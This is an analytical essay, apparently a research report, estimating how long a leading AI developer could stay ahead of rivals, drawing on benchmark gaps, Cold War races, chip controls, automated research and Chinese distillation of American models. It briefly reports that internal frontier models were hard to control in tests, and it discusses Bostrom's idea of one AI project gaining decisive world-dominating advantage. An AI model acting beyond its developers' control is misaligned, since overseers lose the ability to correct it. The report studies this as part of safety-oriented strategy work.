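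Some large leads have not lasted long. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest tier in June 2026, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 98% that autumn.

Claude Mythos Preview had perhaps the most striking lead of the year. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April because it was so good at hacking, though some people suspected its abilities were exaggerated. Epoch reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

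A model that is seven months ahead of a trend doesn't necessarily give its developer a seven-month lead over competitors. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated company network. By late July, four publicly released closed models had done it, and so had Kimi K3, in one attempt out of ten. K3 was much less reliable than the best American models, but an open-weight developer had reached the same milestone little more than three months later.

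### What public scores miss

Companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Anthropic's "Model 2" was one example in August. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely.

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, compared with 156.2 for the best public model in February. To Anthropic's staff, it would have looked about four months ahead of the field. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on 23 April, and its own staff must have had that model for some time before then. Anthropic's real lead in general ability was therefore less than two months,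 if it had one at all.

The gap between public models probably understates the American lead over China, because the two leading American developers may be holding back much stronger models while Chinese developers publish theirs quickly. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the US could by itself add about a month to the lead. But both American developers have unreleased models, so that doesn't show which of the two is ahead.

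Benchmark saturation can also hide a lead. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's software, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A far more capable successor could hardly score any higher. Weaker models can still improve on the same tests, so they will seem to catch up. This is why Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks. They argue that each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Epoch's index reduces the problem by adding harder tests, but it can do so only once someone has written them.

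High scores can also overstate what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried those two models and four others on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Such overstatement distorts a lead only if it is greater for some models than for others. Epoch has some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is larger than the index suggests. CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with this explanation.

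### The second American lab and the best Chinese lab

The second-placed American lab's measured lag is usually under two months, though the index isn't precise enough to say with confidence whether that lab is Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a span equal to five and a half months of progress. Some of that error affects all models alike, so comparisons between models are more precise than the range suggests, but a two-point lead is still well within the margin of error. Even the doubled score on the Remote Labor Index amounts to a lead of only about five months on a rough conversion.

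The observed lead in the formula is L − S. If it is two months, the leader would have six months only if its closest rival chose to wait another four months, or if the leader had a secret lead much larger than the one Anthropic seems to have had with Mythos Preview.

Estimates of how far the best Chinese lab trails the American frontier centre on about six months. The most careful estimates from 2026 range from four months, for K3 at its launch, to eight, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests. Tuning to benchmarks and the existence of unreleased American models both suggest that the true lag is near the upper end of this range or above it. An American lead of six months over China is quite plausible today, and more likely than not if unreleased models are counted.

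That lead might not hold if the leader slowed down. Chinese models get some of their ability from American inputs, including distillation, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They argue that a planner should ask how large the gap would be during a slowdown, which today's lag does not measure. An American leader could use its six-month lead over China only if the other American lab was also willing to wait.

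## How long have rivals taken to match earlier breakthroughs?

Today's gaps come from only a few years of one industry, so older races are a useful comparison. Across weapons, spacecraft and AI models, the second party has taken between one month and five years to catch up. It often learned from what the first had published or failed to hide, so these lags correspond to L − S, the lead that remains after copying.

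### Ordinary products

The economist Edwin Mansfield made some of the first systematic measurements of how fast firms' information reaches competitors, in a survey of 100 American firms published in 1985. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

Once rivals know about a new product, they still need time to develop their own version. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied this step in 1981, using 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they timed both innovator and imitator from the start of applied research to the product's launch. On average, the imitator took about 70% as long as the innovator and spent about 65% as much. Rivals had already imitated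 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose.

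The lag depends on when the imitator starts as well as on the 70% figure. Suppose a product takes three years to develop. A rival that starts on launch day needs another 25 months. A rival that hears about the project after 15 months, the middle of Mansfield's range, and starts immediately will finish in month 40, four months behind. The lag would probably be longer than that, since a finished product is easier to copy than one the rival has only heard about. If a new generation of AI takes a year to develop, a rival that starts on launch day will be a little over eight months behind.

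Ideas seem to spread much more slowly when measured by citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag between one firm's scientific paper and another firm's citation of it was 3.3 years, and 4.8 years for technology. But a firm can understand and copy an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it, so these figures are weak evidence of how long Magma would stay ahead.

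### Superpower races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The lags between the first country and the second were:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 |
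| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 |

The median of the six lags is 20 months, which is within Karnofsky's window of six to 24 months, but none of the individual lags falls in that window. Three are four months or shorter, and three are at least three years.

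Bostrom calls the figures behind this pattern very approximate and says that they depend on which capabilities count as equivalent. His 36-month lag for the fusion bomb runs to a 1955 Soviet design that got most of its power from fusion, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion bomb. In spaceflight, he counts Alan Shepard's flight of May 1961, which never reached orbit. John Glenn orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin. Counting the 1953 bomb and Glenn's flight instead would put two of the six lags inside the window.

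Bostrom concluded that the leader in developing a strategic technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead. He compared these leads with the length of a "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it, to judge whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of an edge to dominate the world completely. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

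In his example of a one-year takeoff, the leader starts six months ahead of its rival. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three to reach strong superintelligence, so it finishes in month 12. The rival starts in month six and doesn't reach the nine-month stage until month 15. In this example, a six-month lead, the shortest in Karnofsky's window, is enough to decide the contest.

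Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply published with KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*. He argued that new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to dominate, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump. Christiano's argument concerns how much a lead is worth, and even a lead too small for world domination could give Magma time to test its systems.

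The superpower lags may also be long because there were few serious contenders. Bostrom points out that if projects' finishing times are normally distributed, the expected gap between first and second shrinks slowly as projects are added. With a standard deviation of one year, the gap averages 13.5 months for two projects, 8 months for five and about 6.5 months for ten. AI has more than two serious developers, so its leads should be shorter than those of the Cold War even if nothing else differed.

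### GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1

A company can match a breakthrough privately long before anyone can download an equivalent model. The table gives approximate lags for three of OpenAI's advances, counted from publication or release.

| OpenAI model | First private match | First open match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9–12 months (Gemini Ultra or Claude 3 Opus) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
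| o1-preview (September 2024) | 2 months, in mathematics (R1-Lite-Preview) | 4 months (DeepSeek R1) |

The GPT-3 figures come from Ben Cottier, who studied nine large language models and consulted about 30 experts for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020 but did not publish it until a year later, so for that year outsiders could not have known that OpenAI had lost its lead.

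The seven months are also counted from GPT-3's publication to the other model's completion. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper in about January 2020, four months before it did. If so, the lag between the finished models was at least 11 months.

Meta's OPT-175B only just counts as an open match for GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, right at Cottier's cutoff, and researchers needed Meta's approval to download it. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

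The two lags had different causes. Google and DeepMind already had enough computing power, data and engineers, but had not realised how useful large language models were or how predictably they improved with size. Once they had seen GPT-3, they built their own. Meta and other followers had to find the computing power and expertise, which became cheaper as they waited. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 but $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

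How long developers of closed models took to match GPT-4 depends on which rival model counts as a match. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, with scores above GPT-4's on most standard tests, but didn't release it until February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The lag between finished models could have been as long as 16 months, from the end of GPT-4's training to Gemini Ultra's announcement. Among open models, TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

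The lag of open models behind closed ones was already shortening by the end of 2024. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after seven months, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and instead matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of almost ten months.

Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model much sooner. In November 2024, DeepSeek released a preview of its R1 model that it said equalled o1-preview on two mathematics tests. It published the weights of the full R1 in January 2025, less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the finished o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to the finished o1. Just after o1's release, the best downloadable model had trailed it by 20 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science questions and by 29 on hard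 mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI.

R1 may have matched o1 less closely than it seemed. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models across 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. But it also found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and only four to six months behind on public ones. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 appeared.

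### Which record fits TAI?

The atomic bomb is a poor guide to AI. A country that knew how to build one still needed years to produce the uranium or plutonium, and the pioneers kept their work secret, although spying helped the Soviet Union catch up. The closest equivalent to these materials in AI is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet by October 2026, according to Epoch AI, a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A shortage of chips has so far delayed followers by months, rather than the years caused by a shortage of plutonium.

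Mansfield's firms are a closer comparison because, like AI developers, they were companies competing for customers. He chose his products more or less at random, while people remember GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 because they were unusually large advances. The AI lags are therefore probably longer than the time rivals take to match a typical improvement.

But Mansfield's imitators often had to build factories, and in some industries patents delayed them too. In his sample, patents delayed the first imitator by less than a few months in about half of cases, but by at least four years in about 15%. AI developers mostly don't face either problem. They buy chips from the same suppliers, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. A rival can also start testing a new model within minutes of its release to learn what it can do.

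Past AI breakthroughs are the best guide to how quickly rivals would match TAI, though there are only three cases. They suggest that the nearest private rival would match a visible breakthrough in two to 12 months, and that an open model would do so in four to 24 months. The lower half of each range deserves more weight because rivals matched the most recent breakthrough fastest. A six-month lead over the nearest rival is plausible after a large advance, but in these cases the nearest rival never took two years to catch up.

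Rivals could see all three breakthroughs, however, whereas Magma might hide its own. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. If DeepMind had then needed the same seven months to build Gopher, OpenAI's lead would have lasted about 13 months.

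## What could widen a lead before transformative AI arrives?

A developer can widen its lead through secrecy, by having more computing power or money than its rivals, by keeping its best model for its own staff, or by being the first to automate its research with AI. The two leading American developers are less than two months apart, so these advantages would have to add more than four months to bring the leader into Karnofsky's window.

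### Computing power and money

Developers use computing power to train models, serve customers and test research ideas, and Epoch AI finds that testing takes the largest share. A company with fewer chips therefore trains smaller models and also learns more slowly how to train better ones. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save a larger proportion of computing power in larger training runs, which helps the richest developers most.

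Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could keep up. Such a developer might invent better methods, but the richest companies have produced most of the important ones, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices. It might also copy the leader's methods, but the leader can copy its methods too. Distillation looks more useful, and Epoch AI guesses it could cut the computing power needed several-fold. That probably isn't enough to close a tenfold gap, though the evidence is thin.

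If every developer's computing power triples each year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips has the computing power the leader had 25 months ago. If distillation and copying let the rival get five times as much out of each chip, its effective disadvantage is only twofold, or less than eight months. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a very large gap in chips can coexist with a measured lag of four to eight months.

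The spending gap is also large. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Chips and money are a poorer guide to how American companies rank against each other. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, probably more than any other American company, while OpenAI had 5–10%. Yet Google's best released model was more than four months behind Anthropic's in September 2026. Meta was over six months behind, although it had reportedly offered researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

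### Could chip controls secure 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the boldest public claim about a future lead. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they act soon. They would have to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic estimated that the American lead at the time was "at least several months".

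The argument starts from China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei's total output of processing power is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic thinks only chips are holding Chinese developers back, because they have skilled researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy.

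According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones by getting round the export controls on chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia, on chips they could not legally import. Chinese developers also distil American models and use them as research assistants. Anthropic expects that if governments closed these routes, the shortage of chips would matter more each year, because a company that can run more experiments also finds better algorithms.

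Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China doesn't match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030. In the other, governments have left the loopholes open and China is only a few months behind.

Anthropic does not explain how it converts a chip advantage into months of lead. Under the tripling assumption, an 11-fold advantage amounts to 26 months, so the claim is at least the right order of magnitude. But national totals exaggerate the advantage, because each country's chips are spread over many companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. It then imagined China concentrating two-thirds of its chips in one national project, which would have 10% of the world total, while the largest American project had 15–20%.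 The American advantage is fivefold between the countries but only 1.5-fold to twofold between the projects, which amounts to a lead of four to eight months.

If the national ratio rose to 11 and each country concentrated its chips to the same degree, the leading American project would have 3.3 to 4.4 times as much computing power as the Chinese one. That would give it a lead of 13 to 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range. But if copying still doubled what the Chinese project got from each chip, the lead would shrink to five to nine months. Anthropic's range therefore seems attainable only if both policies work.

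Anthropic would also benefit commercially from both, since Chinese companies offer cheaper alternatives to its products. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in June, days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check the figures, although the evidence of a chip shortage in China doesn't come only from Anthropic. Epoch AI also expects the capability gap not to narrow much over the next two or three years, and quotes the head of Zhipu as saying it may be widening.

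In the ChinAI article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared Anthropic's paper to religious dogma. He points out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the company has since moved the date to 2028. Ding's own research found that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. He also objects to the paper's use of only two scenarios, and to the idea of separate American and Chinese AI industries, since American companies such as Perplexity offer Chinese models.

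Ding's doubts about timing look weaker now that the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year. His historical evidence is mostly about how slowly technologies spread, which affects the value of a lead more than its length. His objection to chip controls is more relevant. If AI takes ten years or more to have a major effect, the controls may push China to build its own chip industry more than they hold it back.

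Chan also thinks the controls slow China now but may speed up its chipmaking later. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Chinese chipmakers aim to raise their output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one or two years. This growth is compatible with Huawei's falling share in Anthropic's figures, as long as Nvidia grows faster.

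China could take years to catch up in chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to accept a lag in computing power and models for about ten years while its chipmakers catch up. The AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the United States enforced its controls and extended them to chipmaking equipment. With lax enforcement, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030. Chip controls are therefore much more likely to produce a long lead if TAI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2035.

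### The November rule

The US government has since acted on one of the loopholes. When Anthropic wrote its paper, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their use over the internet. A bill to change this had passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 but had not passed the Senate. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule took effect that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. American developers were also clamping down on distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as suddenly under pressure from both measures.

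Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Longer intervals between releases would increase a developer's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. Ignoring smaller updates, a developer that is 4.4 months behind at each release and releases a model every six months is 10.4 months behind just before the next one, and 7.4 months behind on average. With 12 months between releases, the lag reaches 16.4 months and averages 10.4. A company with less computing power would probably also be further behind at each release.

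This would bring Moonshot close to Anthropic's range, but it describes one company in a worst case that hasn't happened. The rule requires licences rather than banning remote access outright, and another Chinese developer might release something better in between. The November estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind is more cautious.

Controls on exports to China also do nothing to separate one American developer from another.

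### Keeping methods secret

Better methods might matter more between American companies, which can buy the same chips, but methods are hard to keep secret. The AI Futures Project argues that all the big companies are within about a year of each other because everyone constantly picks up everyone else's algorithms.

Seeing a rival succeed can be enough to make others start similar work, as happened with GPT-3. Epoch AI points to a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it.

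A rival can't use a stolen or rediscovered idea immediately. In Epoch AI's example, a developer understands a new model's methods on the day of its release but needs another three months for a training run. If the methods take four months to leak, the lead they provide should last about seven months. A leader that kept its methods secret for a year could stay ahead for 15 months, but it would need much better security than AI companies have had so far. Very strict security also slows the leader down. The AI Futures Project notes that researchers confined to a military base without their phones would often quit.

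### When AI does the research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was already becoming an integral part of research at the leading companies in January 2026. If AI takes over most of that research, progress could become much faster. If every company speeds up equally, though, the leader's advantage in capability would grow while its lead in months stayed the same.

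Suppose two companies follow the same path four months apart. Each gains one unit of capability a month until it reaches level 100, where its AI becomes good enough to raise progress to five units a month. The leader reaches level 100 in month 0 and the rival in month 4. Over those four months, the capability gap grows from four units to 20, but the lead stays at four months.

The lead grows only if the rival takes longer than the leader to make the same progress. Suppose the leader gains five units a month after level 100, but the rival has less computing power and gains only 2.5. The rival then needs 12 months to gain the 30 units that took the leader six months, so the lead grows by six months.

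| Level | Leader arrives | Equal rival arrives | Rival with less computing power arrives | Lead over the poorer rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | month 0 | month 4 | month 4 | 4 months |
| 110 | month 2 | month 6 | month 8 | 6 months |
| 120 | month 4 | month 8 | month 12 | 8 months |
| 130 | month 6 | month 10 | month 16 | 10 months |

If TAI arrives at level 105, the poorer rival is only five months behind, because the difference in speed has had little time to widen the gap. If it arrives at level 130, the lead is ten months. To widen its lead, a company therefore needs both a lasting speed advantage and a long enough period of automated research before TAI.

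An advantage in computing power would probably widen a lead. When AI systems do the research, a company with more chips can run more copies of them, so it has more researchers as well as more capacity for experiments. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability between companies even if the ratio of their chips stays the same.

Extra researchers help less if they must wait for chips to test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model, a research staff 1,000 times as large, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. By the same logic, a rival with better human researchers but far fewer chips would struggle to keep up.

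The lead also depends on when the leader lets others use its AI. Suppose it sells the level-100 system to everyone on the day it is finished. The rival, then at level 96, uses it to speed up its own research to five units a month and reaches level 100 in 0.8 months, which cuts the lead from four months to about 24 days. If the leader instead keeps the system to itself for two months, the rival is at level 98 when it gets access and reaches level 100 after 2.4 months. Keeping the best model private could therefore preserve several months of the lead once AI does most of the research, but the leader would lose revenue that it might need for chips.

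So far, leading in AI tools for programmers has not been enough for a company to pull away. Anthropic had an especially strong lead in these tools in early 2026. By midyear OpenAI had narrowed that lead, and many insiders were moving back to OpenAI's tools, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. But both companies were selling their tools to the public, so this doesn't show what would happen if one of them stopped.

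### How long would the fast stretch last?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which automated research might speed itself up. AI could improve its own software, improve chip technology, or help to produce more chips. The software loop could take place inside one company's existing data centres, so it offers a single company the best chance of a long lead. Improving chips and building more factories would take longer, and the suppliers would probably sell to several developers.

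Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that, soon after AI can do AI research, companies could run vastly more automated researchers than there are human ones today. Software improvements now have roughly the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months. Full automation might shorten that doubling time to one or two months.

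The best-known account of such a period is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research and starts three to nine months ahead of the other companies. China trails by three to six months through 2028 and never quite catches up, even after stealing a finished model. These leads are mostly the project's own choices, so they aren't independent evidence that real leads will be similar.

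One of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, no longer expects any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he still expects roughly the same events, perhaps a year or two later. The new model also predicts a slower median takeoff. If only the AI's judgement about which research to pursue improved after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

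Eli Lifland, who raised the question of Magma's lead with Siegmann, now works on these forecasts. He gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within a year of AI that can do all of a company's coding, and a 60% chance of arriving within three years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) uses 18 months as an example of the time between fully automated coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything.

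The length of this period matters because any disadvantage in speed has longer to add up. If the leader takes T months and the rival takes r times as long over the same stretch, then

**final lead = initial lead + (r − 1) × T**

Starting from two months, roughly the gap between the top two American developers today, the final leads in months are:

| Leader's time under automated research | Rival takes 20% longer | Rival takes 50% longer | Rival takes twice as long |
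|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.6 | 11 | 20 |
| 36 months | 9.2 | 20 | 38 |

With an 18-month takeoff, the second American company would have to be about 22% slower for the lead to reach six months. OpenAI and Anthropic are still close after years of competition, so neither can have been that much slower for long. Chinese developers start from further back and, with far fewer chips, are much more likely to take 50% or 100% longer.

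Others expect automation to take much longer. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Ding's example of slow adoption also applies inside AI companies. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand had to reorganise their work around supervising the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop".

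Slow automation could give small differences in speed more time to add up, but it would also give rivals more time to buy chips, hire staff and copy methods, so the differences are less likely to last. By 2040, China might well have enough chips of its own. The 38-month lead in the table assumes that a rival stays at half speed for six years, which is hard to believe given that Moonshot cut its gap to the frontier from 7.5 points to about five in three months.

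### Does a head start grow by itself?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models what happens to a head start once AI can do human work. In the model, one economy leads another in AI technology, use and hardware for three, six, 12 or 24 months. The lead then fades unless feedback sustains it. Better AI may improve itself, wider use may provide data for further improvement, and extra income may pay for more hardware.

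In 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, the two economies moved back towards parity only 20–24% of the time. The length of the head start hardly affected that share, but it did affect how large the income gap became. When investment could adjust quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

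Much of this follows from the way Sytsma set up the model. Its equations are linear, so whether a gap grows or shrinks depends only on the strength of the feedback, not on the length of the head start. Sytsma also let the rate at which a technology gap feeds back on itself vary evenly between −0.3 and 0.5 a year. The rate is therefore positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and these produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The upper limit of 0.5 comes partly from a simplifying assumption that a quarter of the software speed-up from automated research remains after the follower copies what it can.

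Many of the other growing gaps were small. Where the leader didn't reach a 100-fold advantage, its income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher. The simulations show that a lead can grow if automated research compounds faster than rivals can copy it, but they can't show how likely that is. They also cover the years after AI can replace human labour, by which time Magma's window would probably have closed.

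### What pulls rivals back together

Copying should therefore have a large effect on whether a lead grows. In the worked example, the rival with less computing power took 12 months to make the same progress the leader made in six. But the rival can often skip experiments the leader ran to find out which ideas failed. If it needs only 60% as many experiments, and experiments determine its speed, it takes 7.2 months. Its final lag is then 5.2 months instead of ten, which is below Karnofsky's window.

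A saving of 40% may be an overestimate. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study the leaders' models. A follower can see that an approach works without knowing how to make it work on its own hardware and data. If automated research made the leader five times faster, four months of secrecy would hide 20 months of progress at the earlier pace.

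Staff moves are probably the main reason American companies stay close to each other in the race. A senior researcher can bring a rival up to date on months of work in a few conversations, and no company has managed to keep all its best people. But the richest companies can hire from everyone else, which can leave poorer developers further behind. Staff moves would matter less if AI systems did most of the research, because each employee would understand less of it.

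Shared suppliers also limit how far one American company can get ahead. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the best chips, whichever company designs them, and Google and Amazon both design chips that American AI developers use. A company can gain a few months by ordering early or outbidding the others. To keep the advantage, it would have to do this again with every generation of chips, against rivals that also have access to enormous amounts of money.

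If there are several routes to TAI, keeping one of them secret will not hold back every rival. Chinese developers have responded to the shortage of chips with models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, ways of handling long documents with less computation, and less precise arithmetic. Chan thinks that distillation alone cannot explain their progress, partly because American researchers recognise these innovations as genuine.

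These forces are strongest among the leading American companies, which have similar resources, hire from the same pool of people and use the same suppliers. A two-month lead over another American company would therefore probably stay below six months unless the leader kept a research breakthrough secret and automated much of its work before the rival found out. An American lead over China of 12 months or more by 2028 is plausible if the new controls hold and distillation becomes much harder.

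A follower that depends on copying would also be less of a threat if the leader slowed down. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing the American frontier would slow China too, because China would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. A six-month lead over such a follower might therefore give Magma more than six months to work on safety, unlike the same lead over an equally capable American company.

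## Do close rivals turn to espionage, and does it erase a lead?

Lifland and Siegmann suggested, as a question for further research, that one might be able to argue for either of two outcomes. Companies might cooperate, which would give Magma a lead of more than two years, or they might compete and spy on each other, which would leave it with a lead of less than six months. The argument for the shorter lead requires that close rivals choose to compete, that competing rivals steal, that the thefts succeed, and that the leader is left with less than six months. If each of these four steps were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would be only 41% likely to hold.

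Theft between rivals as close as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are less than two months apart, would hardly change the answer. A company two months behind can gain at most two months by stealing, and if it would deploy without waiting, Magma had only two months to begin with. Theft can cut the available time from more than six months to less than six only if the thief is more than six months behind, or would otherwise have waited before deploying. Capable followers are therefore a bigger threat to a six-month window than close rivals are, and today the most important of them are Chinese.

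### Who has copied or stolen what?

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory names the American models each company allegedly used from late 2024 onwards. Z.ai, for example, allegedly extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

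The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By May it was calling the practice "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic competes with these companies, but it is also best placed to see who has been using Claude.

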